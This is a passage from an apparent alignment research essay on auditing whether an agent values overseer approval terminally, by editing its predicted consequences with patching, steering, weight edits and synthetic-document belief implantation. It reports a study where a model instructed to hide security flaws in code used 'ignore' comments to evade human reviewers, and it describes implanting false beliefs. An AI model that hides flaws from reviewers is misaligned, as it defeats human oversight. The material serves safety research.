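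An agent trained on one reward may therefore hold no separable prediction about access. Its critic might have learned to assign approval a value of 7 without representing the reason for that value. The theorem doesn't prove that this happens, because a network's activations can contain more information than its outputs reveal. Interpretability researchers have found signs of planning inside a network that has no explicit model and plays the puzzle game Sokoban. But an auditor can't assume that an agent contains a separate prediction about access that can be edited.

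P-learning needed fewer goals in practice than the theory requires. Letcher and colleagues trained an agent to move the tip of a simulated two-jointed arm to any of four positions. The agent's values were rough, with a normalised error of 0.57, but the model recovered from them had an error of only 0.00012. A new policy trained entirely inside the recovered model did nearly as well as possible at reaching a target velocity, although the original agent had trained only on reaching positions. They have not tested the method in very large environments, and the method does not cover agents that lack learned action values or see only part of their surroundings.

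Recovering a model is not enough to edit an agent's predictions, because the recovered model is the auditor's own copy and changing it does not change the agent. The result shows that the values contain the information needed to recover a model, but it does not identify a component used by the critic that an auditor could alter. P-learning also requires known reward functions, whereas the auditor is trying to find out whether approval is rewarding in itself. While the reward is unknown, the equation fits a high valuation of approval whether approval is itself rewarding or is only expected to lead to reward. The method is better suited to checking an edit than to making one. If the trainers set the agent's goals and know what they are, the auditor could recover the model before and after an edit and see which expectations had changed.

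### Which part of the network stands for an event

In 2022 the alignment proposal *Inner Alignment via Superpowers* suggested something close to a prediction edit, but for training agents rather than testing them. An agent that always has to cross a maze to reach a coin may come to value things that usually lie on the way. The proposal would therefore give the agent occasional "superpowers" during training, such as moving the coin, teleporting, walking through walls or rewriting any square of the grid. An agent that could reach the coin without the usual steps would have less reason to value those steps. If the agent had a world model, the proposal would also let it overwrite the model's latent state during rollouts, so that it could imagine any world it liked and learn from the reward which worlds were good.

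A commenter asked how to train MuZero to do this, and how to identify which part of its world model corresponds to moving the coin. One reply describes pushing the latent state along random directions and letting the agent discover what each one does. That might work for training, since the agent needs only useful variety, but it would not work for an audit. An auditor who pushed the state in an unknown direction and saw the valuation fall could not tell whether the push had removed access, safety or something else.

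*World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, a forum essay, suggests that the search should get easier because many parts of a capable agent have to read from its world model, so the model's contents should settle into a consistent format that all of them can use. The essay gives the example of an AI that plays chess and argues with people. It can keep separate models for the two activities if they never overlap, but a shared model becomes useful if an opponent argues during the game, because what the AI learns from the argument is then relevant to its next move. By the same reasoning, an agent has more use for a shared representation of its overseers' approval if that approval affects many kinds of task. The essay concedes that the evidence from current language models is mixed.

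Recent work on language models bears on whether an auditor could find such a representation by looking at single neurons. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) states the usual view that each neuron contributes to several features and that researchers need further methods to separate them. In October 2026, Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this view is mostly wrong. Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls each a pole. In preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained.

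Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says that the 90% figure depends on how one counts weak activations and defines a single job. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the argument little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that anyone understands less than 0.01% of how leading models work.

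Other researchers have made more specific measurements, some of them before Cammarata's essay appeared. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what makes it fire. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. One neuron fires both for John of the fourth Gospel and for a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper, but it adds "John" to the output in both cases. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's computations can be described about as sparsely with neurons as with the features that researchers extract using a second network. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026),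 Shone and Dunlap steered models' behaviour with individually chosen neurons about as well as with trained methods.

This evidence makes it more likely that an auditor could find neurons for approval and neurons for access in a language model. The prediction that one leads to the other is harder to find. Shone and Dunlap report that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of those neurons represent related concepts. The search also takes longer in larger models. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep their predictions almost intact. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number, and the largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. These studies don't examine a critic or the latent states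 of an agent such as Dreamer, so we don't know whether their findings apply there.

### Predictions written as text

An auditor can skip much of this search if a language-model agent writes down its predictions. In *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next*, published in November 2026, the policy, the critic and the world model are separate adapters (small sets of trained weights added to a larger model) on one frozen language model, Qwen3-4B. The world model takes the recent history and a proposed action, and generates the next observation as the environment would print it. A program adds the action and the predicted text to the history. The critic then estimates the chance that the agent will complete the task, treating the prediction as though it had already come true.

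The researchers used these scores mainly for training. With about the same amount of real interaction, the success rate rose from 63.5% under PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, to 87.5% in ALFWorld, a set of household tasks. In ScienceWorld, which has harder tasks from elementary science, it rose from 39.3% to 52.9%. The finished policy acts without the world model, so editing a prediction would change the critic's output but not this policy's actions. In a separate trial, the agent used the predictions to choose among its four candidate actions. It succeeded in 66.4% of games, compared with 56.9% when it took the most common of the four.

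The world model's accuracy depends on whether the agent has already seen the relevant information. In ALFWorld, it predicted 99.7% of observations word for word when they followed from what the agent had already seen, but only 26% when an action revealed new objects, such as the contents of a closed cupboard. What an overseer will do after approving a piece of work may be similarly hard to predict, unless the agent has seen many such decisions. The auditor should therefore check that the world model predicts access at all before trying to remove that prediction.

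If the world model writes its predictions as text, rewriting that text would be the simplest way to edit them. Suppose the world model writes: "The overseer approves your report. You can now write to the server." The auditor replaces the second sentence with what the world model predicts when the overseer does not approve, perhaps "Your permissions are unchanged." The action, the history and the critic's weights stay the same, and the critic scores both versions. The auditor doesn't have to find a neuron or interpret a vector, and anyone can read what changed. Rewriting the text also leaves the critic intact, whereas editing neurons in a language model that the critic shares with the world model could alter both the critic and the prediction.

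Some evidence already suggests that the critic would respond to edited predictions. When it scored real next observations, the agent succeeded in 70.4% of games. When the researchers deleted newly revealed objects from those observations, success fell to 59.1%, so the critic's choices had depended partly on those words. Its scores can also reflect consequences several steps ahead. One ScienceWorld task requires the agent to focus on a non-living thing and then move it into a box. An agent that focuses on air can keep playing but can never finish, because it can't put the air in the box. The critics scored the state after focusing on air between 0.03 and 0.34, and the state after going to the hallway between 0.54 and 0.80. None of 24 real continuations succeeded after focusing on air, while 19 of 24 succeeded after going to the hallway. But the critic sees the action as well as the predicted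 observation, so the low scores may come partly from the words "focus on air".

The same problem could arise with approval. The critic is built on a language model trained on a lot of text about offices, promotions and trust, so it may score approval as if it brings benefits, whatever the edited text contains. This is especially likely if the benefits come late. The world model predicts one observation at a time, so if access usually arrives a week after approval, the predicted text will include only the approval. Any link between approval and later access will then be inside the critic, where the auditor can't edit it. The auditor would have to extend the prediction over several steps until the access appeared. The world model also outputs only its most likely continuation, so an 80% chance of access appears as a certainty. To work with probabilities like those in the worked example, the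 auditor could sample many continuations and average the critic's scores.

A small change in the score would be hard to interpret. When researchers checked the critic's scores against the success rates of real continuations, the critic had ranked only 57% of 195 pairs of actions correctly. Accuracy was 71% for the quarter of pairs with the largest gaps between scores. Where the true chances of success differed by at least 0.4, the critics' scores differed by only 0.02 to 0.10 on average. A drop of 0.05 after an edit might therefore mean that the agent had lost something important. The auditor should first measure how much the score changes for consequences whose value is known, then compare other changes with those.

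*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) explores both keeping a language-model agent's world model separate from the agent and training one model to predict and act. An auditor could still rewrite any predictions that a combined model wrote down before acting. Finding predictions it didn't write down would require the same search inside the network as for any other agent.

### Effects and correlations

An auditor may find and read a prediction that reflects what usually accompanies approval rather than what approval causes. Suppose careful work pleases the overseer and also passes an automatic check, and the check alone decides who gets access. Approval and access would nearly always occur together, although neither caused the other. A world model trained on the agent's history could predict access accurately from approval, from the quality of the work, or from both, and an auditor could not tell which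 from its accuracy.

*DO-JEPA* (Resani and Shi, 2026) demonstrates the problem in world models that predict latent states. Its synthetic system has four objects arranged in a ring. An action pushes one object, and the effect then spreads to the next ones. Three other variables had no effect on the outcome, but during training a hidden cause gave them a 0.95 correlation with the action. One model had to choose a single variable through which the action entered the system. When the researchers reversed the correlation for the test, this model chose an irrelevant variable in every case. The model with the lowest prediction error had no representation of where the action entered.

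Their remedy is to train on pairs of futures. They save the complete state of a simulator, run it once with an action and once with a reference action, usually doing nothing, and train the model on the difference. The runs are otherwise identical, so the difference is what the action caused. When they also used the immediate differences to teach the model where the action entered, it found the right object in 99.95% of test cases. For a model that learns from images, training on the differences reduced the error in predicted effects by 28.4%, compared with a control trained on the same runs but not on their differences. The method requires a simulator that can be restored exactly, so an auditor could use it with simulated overseers but not with real ones.

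A prediction edit depends on which link the agent's world model contains, whether or not that link is real. If the model predicts access from the quality of the work alone, it has no link between approval and access to cut. If the model infers good work from approval, comparing approval with its absence also compares good work with bad. Before editing, the auditor can run the world model twice from the same latent state, with the same work, and change only whether the overseer approves. If the predicted chance of access is the same both times, the model isn't using approval to predict it, and the auditor should look for the link elsewhere.

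## Making the edit

Once the auditor has found where an agent predicts that approval leads to access, they can edit that prediction in several ways. The briefest edits affect a single imagined future and leave the agent unchanged. The most lasting edits change the agent's weights, the numbers that are set in training and stay fixed while the agent runs, so the false expectation remains until someone reverses the edit. Brief edits are easier to control, but the auditor needs a lasting one if the critic responds only after retraining or if the aim is to watch the agent act on its new expectation for a long time.

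### Replacing a predicted state

The smallest edit changes one step of one rollout. The auditor replaces the world model's prediction of what follows approval with a different one, and the rollout continues from there. This can mean rewriting a sentence about server permissions for a language-model agent, while for an agent like Dreamer it means swapping one latent state for another.

The world model itself can supply the substitute, because many world models predict with some randomness. *Transformers are Sample-Efficient World Models* (2022), which introduced an Atari-playing agent called IRIS, shows four rollouts of a fighting game that begin from the same image. Only the player appears in that image, and the world model generated different types and numbers of opponents in each rollout. An auditor could generate many rollouts that begin with approval and sort them by whether access follows.

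The last step is to change each group's weight. In the worked example, rollouts with access are worth $r_A + 9$ after discounting, and rollouts without it are worth $r_A$. The world model weights them 0.8 and 0.2, which gives $r_A + 7.2$. Changing the weights to 0.1 and 0.9 gives the edited value, $r_A + 0.9$. Reweighting is the closest practical match to changing $P$ in the value equation, and the critic scores only states that the world model could have generated on its own.

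But the two groups may differ in more than access. If the world model tends to predict a colder overseer whenever access doesn't arrive, the critic may be responding to the coldness, so the auditor should compare rollouts that differ only in access. The edit also exists only within the rollout, so it won't affect a critic like Dreamer's, which scores approval without one.

### Activation patching

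Activations are the numbers a network computes from a particular input. Activation patching replaces some of the activations in one run with those from another to see what effect they have. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) explain it in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* with a language model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". A researcher saves one component's activations during that run, then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in" with the saved activations inserted. If the model now outputs "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component matters for recalling where landmarks are.

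For the approval test, the auditor needs two scenarios that differ only in whether approval affects access. In both, the agent hands in the same report and the overseer approves it. In scenario A, the overseer also decides who can write to the server. In scenario B, another team decides, and the overseer's opinion makes no difference. The auditor then takes four steps:

1. Source run: run the agent on scenario B and save the activations that carry its prediction about access.
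2. Target run: run the agent on scenario A and record the critic's valuation.
3. Swap: run scenario A again with the saved activations in place of the originals.
4. Measured difference: subtract the valuation in the target run from the valuation after the swap.

In the worked example, the valuation should fall by 6.3, from $r_A + 7.2$ to $r_A + 0.9$. Subtracting the 0.9 for going without approval leaves $r_A$, as before.

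The overseer approves the report in both scenarios because, if the source run contained a rejection, the saved activations might encode it along with the loss of access, and both would lower the valuation.

A patch lasts for only one run, so the auditor has to repeat it at each imagined step to maintain the expectation through a rollout. The auditor can also patch in the reverse direction, inserting scenario A's activations into scenario B. This should raise the valuation by 6.3 if those activations are enough to produce the expectation of access.

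*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) presents software that makes both kinds of swap in reward models, which resemble critics in that they score a language model's answers. Nadaf also tried a method that takes less compute, calculating how much each component contributes to the score without swapping anything. On about 695 pairs of answers per model, the two methods disagreed about which components mattered, perhaps because other components compensate when one changes. The average rank correlation between the methods was −0.256 in one reward model and −0.027 in the other. An auditor therefore has to make the swap rather than rely on a calculation of its effect.

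### Shifting activations along a direction

Sometimes there is no suitable second scenario to take activations from. The auditor can then use a probe. A linear probe that reads access from a latent state gives each activation a weight, and together these weights define a direction. Moving the latent state one way along that direction should make access look more likely to the rest of the network, and moving it the other way should make access look less likely. If $h$ is the latent state and $v$ is the direction, scaled to length 1, then the edited state is

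$$h' = h + (p - v \cdot h)\,v$$

where $v \cdot h$ is the probe's present reading and $p$ is its typical reading when approval makes no difference. Using a typical reading is safer than pushing by an arbitrary amount, which could take the latent state far outside its normal range.

This kind of edit became well known through Othello-GPT, a network trained only on transcripts of moves in the board game Othello. In 2023, Li and colleagues reported that its activations recorded the state of the board, though the network had never seen the board. When they altered that record, the network's predicted moves changed to suit the altered board. Neel Nanda's follow-up, *Actually Othello-GPT has a linear emergent world*, showed that simple directions were enough to represent the squares. *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance* (2025) reports that explicitly training a network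 to model the state of a puzzle cube made the state easier to read with probes and the network easier to steer. Agents with explicit world models may therefore be easier to edit than Othello-GPT was.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) went further in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* and changed an agent's plans. Their agent is the network mentioned earlier that plays Sokoban, a game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. It has no separate world model. For each square of the board, they trained one probe to read the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square, and another to read the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either probe could also give "never", meaning that the agent would not make that move.

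They then built levels that had a short solution and a long one. The agent normally takes the short one. To change its mind, they added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares on the short route, and a vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. They counted a success when the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they added vectors of similar length from untrained, random probes. They used 200 levels of each kind and five probes for each condition:

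| Layer edited | Agent's route: trained probes | Agent's route: random probes | Box's route: trained probes | Box's route: random probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The trained probes worked much better than random vectors at every layer, so the agent does use these representations to choose its route. On the agent's route, the random vectors averaged about 30%, but their standard deviations were between 33 and 38 percentage points, so some diverted the agent often and others hardly ever. An auditor who tried only one random direction could easily misjudge how much effect an arbitrary edit has.

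Bush and colleagues had to reapply the "never" vectors at every step, because the agent recomputes its activations as it goes and a shift can otherwise fade. They measured what the agent did, whereas the approval test would measure how an agent's critic valued the result.

*What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) reports the closest experiment on explicit world models. It studied IRIS and DIAMOND after both had learned the Atari games Breakout and Pong. DIAMOND generates images by gradually removing noise. In Breakout, linear probes read the paddle's position almost perfectly in both models. They were less accurate for the ball, explaining 85% of the variation in its horizontal position in IRIS and 81% in DIAMOND, and under 60% of the variation in its vertical position.

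Zhang then shifted the activations in one layer of IRIS along the probes' directions while it modelled Breakout. Larger shifts changed the predictions more, with correlations of about 0.97. Shifts along the paddle's direction changed the predictions about 16 times as much as shifts along the ball's.

These results show that the shifts affected the predictions, but they don't show that the predicted ball or paddle moved to the intended place. Zhang measured only how far the predicted probabilities moved from their original values, and a large enough shift in almost any direction might move them too. The paper doesn't compare these shifts with shifts in random directions, and it reports no shifts in DIAMOND. An auditor would need to confirm that a shift along the access direction lowers the predicted chance of access in particular, for example by decoding the edited rollouts.

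*Causal State Variables in V-JEPA 2 Latents* does include such a comparison, for a model that learns from video. Removing the part of the activations that represents the direction of motion had 43 times the effect of removing random directions. But that part took up 57% of the model's latent dimensions. If access were spread as widely through an agent's latent state, removing it would probably disturb many other things too.

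### Rewriting weights

A change to the weights affects every later run. The best-known method for making one is ROME, which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022 to change facts in language models. It begins with causal tracing. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a language model that gave "Seattle" a probability of 92.3% as the city where the Space Needle stands. When noise garbled the name "Space Needle", the probability fell to 0.1%. Restoring the original internal states a few at a time, with the noise still in place, shows which of them raise the probability again.

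ROME then changes one weight matrix $W$, in a layer that tracing suggests is important on average. *Scalpel and Brush* (2026) gives the form of the change, a rank-one update:

$$W' = W + u v^{\mathsf{T}}$$

For an input $x$, the layer's output changes from $Wx$ to $Wx + u\,(v \cdot x)$. The edit adds the vector $u$ in proportion to how closely the input matches $v$, and hardly affects inputs that don't match. For the approval test, $v$ would match the activations for an overseer's approval, and $u$ would push the prediction away from new permissions and towards unchanged ones. But ROME was designed for facts about a named subject, and a world model may store a link between two events in an agent's future differently.

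MEMIT extended the approach to thousands of facts at once, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists AlphaEdit, from 2025, as a later method that also uses causal tracing. Training on documents has since outperformed these weight-editing methods for implanting beliefs. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) compared instructions in the prompt, localised weight edits such as AlphaEdit, and further training on documents, using 24 false facts and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The weight edits largely failed to make the model use the new facts in its reasoning. Instructions worked until someone challenged the model, and document training held up best.

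### Training on documents

The method that did best, synthetic document fine-tuning, trains a language model further on documents that treat a false claim as true. Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*. They first write a detailed description of a world in which the claim holds, and extract its key facts. For each fact, a language model lists the types of document that might mention it, plans particular documents, writes several versions of each, and revises them to be more realistic and consistent. In the main experiments, Wang and colleagues trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on 40,000 such documents. They originally reported that revision helped a great deal, but in June 2025 they traced much of that benefit to a bug that had made the first drafts unusually poor.

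To measure belief, they asked the model multiple-choice and open questions about the claim. In the hardest test, they described both the true and the false version and asked which was more likely. The method implanted all but the most implausible claims. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve a physics problem, but rejected it when shown both versions.

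A claim about who gets access to a server is far more plausible than a new law of gravity, so it should be easier to implant. The auditor might describe a company where a separate office assigns permissions by rota, regardless of the overseers' opinions. The documents could include staff handbooks, support tickets and minutes of meetings. They should explain how permissions work without saying that approval is worthless or that nobody cares about it, because such statements could lead the agent to value approval less for reasons unrelated to access.

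A model can learn a claim without using it. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, calls this the saliency problem in *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*. Its models could state the implanted facts when asked, but often didn't use them in the tests that mattered. If the critic didn't use an implanted fact about access, its valuation wouldn't change, and an auditor could mistake that for terminal value. Making the documents more like the test situation helped, as did leaving out the ordinary web text that other researchers mix in. Apollo typically used about 9,600 documents, or 20.5 million tokens (short pieces of text). One of its trained models ended 2–10% of its answers in gibberish.

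A model can also act on a claim without believing it. Wang and colleagues instructed a model to hide security flaws in code and trained it on the false claim that human reviewers skip any code marked with an "ignore" comment. The model sometimes used such comments, even though it recognised the claim as false in the hardest test. Simply stating the claim in the model's instructions also worked. The approval test depends on whether the world model predicts access when it evaluates approval, so the auditor should measure that prediction and not rely on what the agent says when asked.

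Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that training on a narrow subject biases a model's activations strongly enough for simple tools to identify the subject. This bias might change the scores of a critic that reads those activations. If the world model and the critic are separate adapters on one language model, the auditor can train only the world model's adapter. The auditor could also train a second agent on the same number of documents about an irrelevant consequence of approval, such as which archive stores the report, to measure how much the training itself affects the valuation.

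Dreamer doesn't read documents, but the auditor could edit its world model by changing the records of what followed approval in stored episodes, then retraining the model on them. The auditor would keep the critic's weights fixed for the first measurement and could retrain the critic afterwards to reveal any stored value.

### Choosing where to edit

Knowing where a network stores a prediction may not help in choosing where to edit it. Hase and colleagues tested this with 652 facts that the language model GPT-J already got right. For each fact, they measured how strongly causal tracing pointed to a layer and how well the editing method ROME worked there. The two were almost unrelated. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing result raised this only to 94.8%. In the layer that ROME edits by default, stronger tracing results went with slightly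 less successful edits.

ROME worked well in almost every layer tested, including layers where tracing found little sign of the fact. We therefore can't tell which layer is best to edit from where a fact is found, or conclude from a successful edit that the fact was stored in that layer.

Later studies have qualified this finding. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) found that causal tracing can depend on the wording of a prompt. Tracing located the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris at layer 12, 16 or 20, depending on the sentence used. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied two language models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. The correlation between tracing results and the best layers for editing was 0.98 in one model but only 0.33 in the other. That study chose where to edit by measuring results directly. An auditor would do well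 to copy this approach by trying the edit in several places and keeping the one that changes the predicted chance of access while changing other predictions least.

### Dormant pathways

An edit can also produce the expected result by a mechanism that the network never normally uses. Makelov and colleagues showed how this can happen when a patch changes one direction instead of a whole component. Suppose one direction in the activations differs between the source and target runs, but no later part of the network reads it. A second direction can strongly affect the output, but has the same value in both runs. Neither direction carries the information from input to output. A direction halfway between them can still appear to do so:

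$$v = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\left(v_{\text{disconnected}} + v_{\text{dormant}}\right)$$

If the source run is 2 units higher than the target run along the disconnected direction, its reading along $v$ is $\sqrt{2}$ higher. Patching along $v$ then adds $\sqrt{2}\,v$, which is 1 unit along each direction. The change along the disconnected direction has no effect, but the change along the dormant direction alters the output, even though neither run had any activity along that direction. A researcher would see the output change as predicted and wrongly conclude that the network uses $v$.

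They also showed that such a patch is approximately equivalent to a rank-one weight edit. ROME could therefore work by activating a dormant pathway, whether or not the fact is stored in the weights it changes. This would explain why ROME succeeds in so many layers, as Hase and colleagues found.

Researchers dispute how often this happens. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) argues that the definition is so broad that it counts some good explanations as illusions, and that the examples found in practice were artefacts of how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their patches. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) then showed that common interventions often produce activations outside a network's normal range. For example, if the normal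 activations fill a circle of radius $r$, combining the horizontal position of one point on its edge with the vertical position of another can give a point outside the circle, $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre. Leaving the normal range is sometimes harmless because later layers ignore the difference, but sometimes it activates a hidden pathway.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, measured the problem by planting hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts, and switching them off showed which interventions had depended on them. In one task, the model chose between "he" and "she", and an optimiser searched for a direction that would change its choice. For three of the four kinds of pathway, 81–100% of the optimiser's successes worked mostly through the planted pathways.

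In unmodified models, no more than 0.8% of successful standard interventions relied on neurons working outside their normal range, which is reassuring about ordinary patches. But checking for out-of-range neurons caught at most 2.6% of the cases in which a planted pathway kept every neuron within its normal range and only the combination was unusual. Measuring how far an edited activation lay from normal ones didn't help much either. On the pronoun task, the successes that used a planted pathway were often closer to normal than the genuine ones.

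For the approval test, the auditor should choose the direction by how well it predicts access, before looking at the valuation. Searching for the direction that lowers the valuation most could instead find a shortcut to the critic's score that has nothing to do with access. The auditor should also check the result against the effect of patching in the whole component from a natural run.

### When the critic reads the edited activations

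A prediction edit should change the valuation only through the predicted consequences. If the critic also reads the activations that the auditor edits, the edit can change the critic's score directly, even if those consequences stay the same. Dreamer can have this problem because its critic reads the same latent states that its world model predicts from. Language models may have it too. *Actually Othello-GPT has a linear emergent world* describes a network in which many early parts jointly compute one world model and many later parts use it. A critic built on such a network would be one of those later parts, so it could read the edited activations directly.

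The reward models that Nadaf studied show how a direct effect arises. Their score is a weighted sum of the final activations $h$, plus a constant:

$$\text{score} = w \cdot h + b$$

Adding a vector $\delta$ to $h$ changes the score by $w \cdot \delta$, whatever the model predicts. If $\delta$ has length 3, $w$ has length 7, and the cosine of the angle between them is −0.3, the score falls by $3 \times 7 \times 0.3 = 6.3$. In the worked example, the score is expected to fall by the same amount when approval stops bringing access, so the auditor could attribute the whole fall to a changed prediction when no prediction had changed.

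The two vectors probably overlap somewhat. An agent that has learned to value access will give high scores to states likely to lead to it, so the direction that distinguishes those states will tend to point towards higher scores in general. The direct effect isn't always an error, since a latent state may itself encode the expectation of access, and the critic may be using that information. But a fall in the score can't show whether the critic responded to the loss of access or to a general push downwards.

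The cleanest remedy is to separate the two routes. In an agent like Dreamer, the auditor can give the edited latent state to the world model and the original one to the critic, then have the critic score the imagined states that follow. Some designs make this easier. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that the policy in IRIS chooses its actions from images rather than latent states. A critic that also worked from images would respond to an edit only if the edit changed the imagined image.

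When the routes can't be separated, the auditor needs a control edit of equal size in a direction unrelated to access. Bush and colleagues used random vectors of matched length as controls. If the access edit lowers the valuation by 6.3 and the control edits hardly change it, the fall probably isn't due to general disruption.

However, comparing the access edit only with random edits is too easy a test. One of Nadaf's reward models has 4,096 activations at each layer, so a random direction is almost at right angles to $w$, with a typical cosine of about 1/64. A random edit of length 3 would therefore change the score in the example by only about 0.3, and the access edit would look special even if its whole effect were direct.

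A stricter control uses a vector that has the same length as the access edit and the same overlap with $w$, but leaves the predicted chance of access unchanged. The auditor could start with the direction for something the agent doesn't care about, such as which printer produces the report, and adjust it until the overlap matches. If the critic is more complicated than a weighted sum, the gradient of its score can replace $w$ when the edit is small. If the matched control lowers the valuation as much as the access edit does, the drop isn't evidence that the agent valued approval for the access it brings.

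## Checking that the model's other beliefs stay coherent

A prediction edit is meant to change one expectation, but beliefs that depend on that expectation should change with it. For example, an agent that stops expecting approval to bring access should also stop assuming that an approved colleague has access, but it should still believe that overseers approve of careful work. Unless the edited belief is coherent with the model's other beliefs, an auditor who sees the valuation change can't tell what the critic responded to.

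### Four checks

An auditor can question a language-model agent in words. With an agent like Dreamer, the auditor would have to decode rollouts or use probes to get the same answers. The examples here assume an edit that makes the agent believe a separate office assigns permissions by rota.

| Check | A question about approval | What a failure could do to the valuation |
|---|---|---|
| The consequences follow | An overseer has just approved another agent's report. Can that agent now write to the server? | Approval still seems useful by another route, so the valuation stays too high. |
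| Unrelated beliefs stay put | Does approval still mean that the overseer thought the work was good? | The valuation changes for reasons other than access. |
| The agent uses the belief as well as stating it | The agent needs the server tonight. Whom does it ask? | The critic never receives the new prediction, so the valuation doesn't change. |
| The belief survives further reasoning | Overseers help agents they trust. Won't approval bring access in the end? | The valuation returns to its old level as the agent thinks. |

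The action in the third question should serve only to get access. An agent that values approval for its own sake will keep trying to please its overseer even after a successful edit, so the auditor can't take approval-seeking as a sign that the edit failed.

### Keeping the overall chance of access the same

Probabilities have to agree with one another too. In the running example, the agent expects access with probability 0.8 after approval and 0.1 without it. If approval occurs half the time, the overall probability of access is

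$$0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.45$$

Setting both conditional probabilities to 0.1 lowers the overall probability of access to 0.1. If the agent still expects access 45% of the time, its beliefs contradict each other. If it accepts the lower figure, it has to explain why access has become so rare, perhaps by concluding that the company has stopped trusting its agents.

Setting both probabilities to 0.45 leaves the total unchanged and still removes the advantage that approval gets from access. Approval is then worth $r_A + 4.05$ and its absence 4.05, a difference of $r_A$. The agent's expected value, averaged over approval and its absence, stays at $0.5\,r_A + 4.05$, while the edit to 0.1 lowers it to $0.5\,r_A + 0.9$.

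Information theory gives a way to measure the disturbance. Relative entropy, $D$, is the average strength of the evidence that each episode from the old world provides against the new belief. If an edit gives access the same probability $p$ with and without approval, and doesn't change how often approval occurs, then

$$D = I(\text{approval};\text{access}) + D(0.45 \,\|\, p)$$

The first term is the information that approval carried about access before the edit, which is 0.40 bits here. It is the same for any edit that breaks the link between them. The second term measures the change in the overall probability. It is 0 when $p$ is 0.45 and 0.59 bits when $p$ is 0.1. An agent that remembers its past therefore has less than half as much evidence per episode against the edit that keeps the overall probability at 0.45 as against the one that lowers it to 0.1.

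By a cruder measure, the two edits are equally large, since each changes the predicted outcome in 35% of cases. Preserving the overall probability of access also requires editing two predictions instead of one. The right value of $p$ depends on how often the agent expects approval, so the auditor should measure this expectation before choosing $p$. For an agent that expects approval 90% of the time, the overall probability of access is 0.73.

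### How far the edit should spread

Even if the probabilities are right, the edit may spread through the agent's beliefs about people. The agent might conclude that overseers don't repay good work, that their praise is insincere, or that cooperation is pointless. Any of these beliefs could change the valuation. An agent that values sincere approval for its own sake may care less about approval it considers insincere, and the auditor would wrongly conclude that it had wanted approval for the access it brought.

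Now suppose the edit doesn't spread. The agent no longer predicts access directly from approval, but it still believes that approval earns trust and that trusted agents get access. It can combine these beliefs to infer the old benefit again. If it does so in half of its rollouts, its average predicted chance of access after approval is 0.45, compared with 0.1 without approval. That difference is worth $0.9 \times 0.35 \times 10 = 3.15$, so an agent that wants approval only as a means would appear to give it a terminal value of 3.15.

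No general rule determines how far a change of belief should spread. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) lists twelve unsolved problems and traces several of them to old disputes in philosophy about how a rational person should revise beliefs. One problem is that a new fact is often compatible with many possible worlds. For example, if the British prime minister no longer lived at 10 Downing Street, they could live in many other places. Similarly, the belief that approval does not bring access leaves the reason open. The overseers may have lost their authority, become mean or stopped trusting this particular agent, and each explanation has its own effect on how attractive approval seems.

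They also point out that what a rational agent concludes from new evidence depends on its background beliefs. An agent that already thinks its company is bureaucratic may accept the rota without further thought, while one that thinks its overseers are all-powerful may suspect a punishment. Before the edit, the auditor should find out what the agent believes about its overseers, because a conclusion that seems strange afterwards could be reasonable given those beliefs.

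The auditor can limit the spread by supplying the explanation. Slocum and colleagues do this in the world description that precedes document training. For example, if gravity follows an inverse cube law, the description can state whether the Earth's year changes length or something keeps it the same. For approval, the description could state that the rota is a security rule, and that overseers still trust the agents they approve and would give them access if they could. This preserves the trust but stops the model from inferring that trusted agents get access.

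A single explanation may have side effects that the auditor hasn't thought of. Repeating the test with a different explanation, such as a lottery or an automatic system that ignores overseers, would help. If approval's advantage falls by about the same amount each time, the fall is more likely to come from the loss of access, which is all the explanations have in common.

### Whether the consequences follow and other facts stay put

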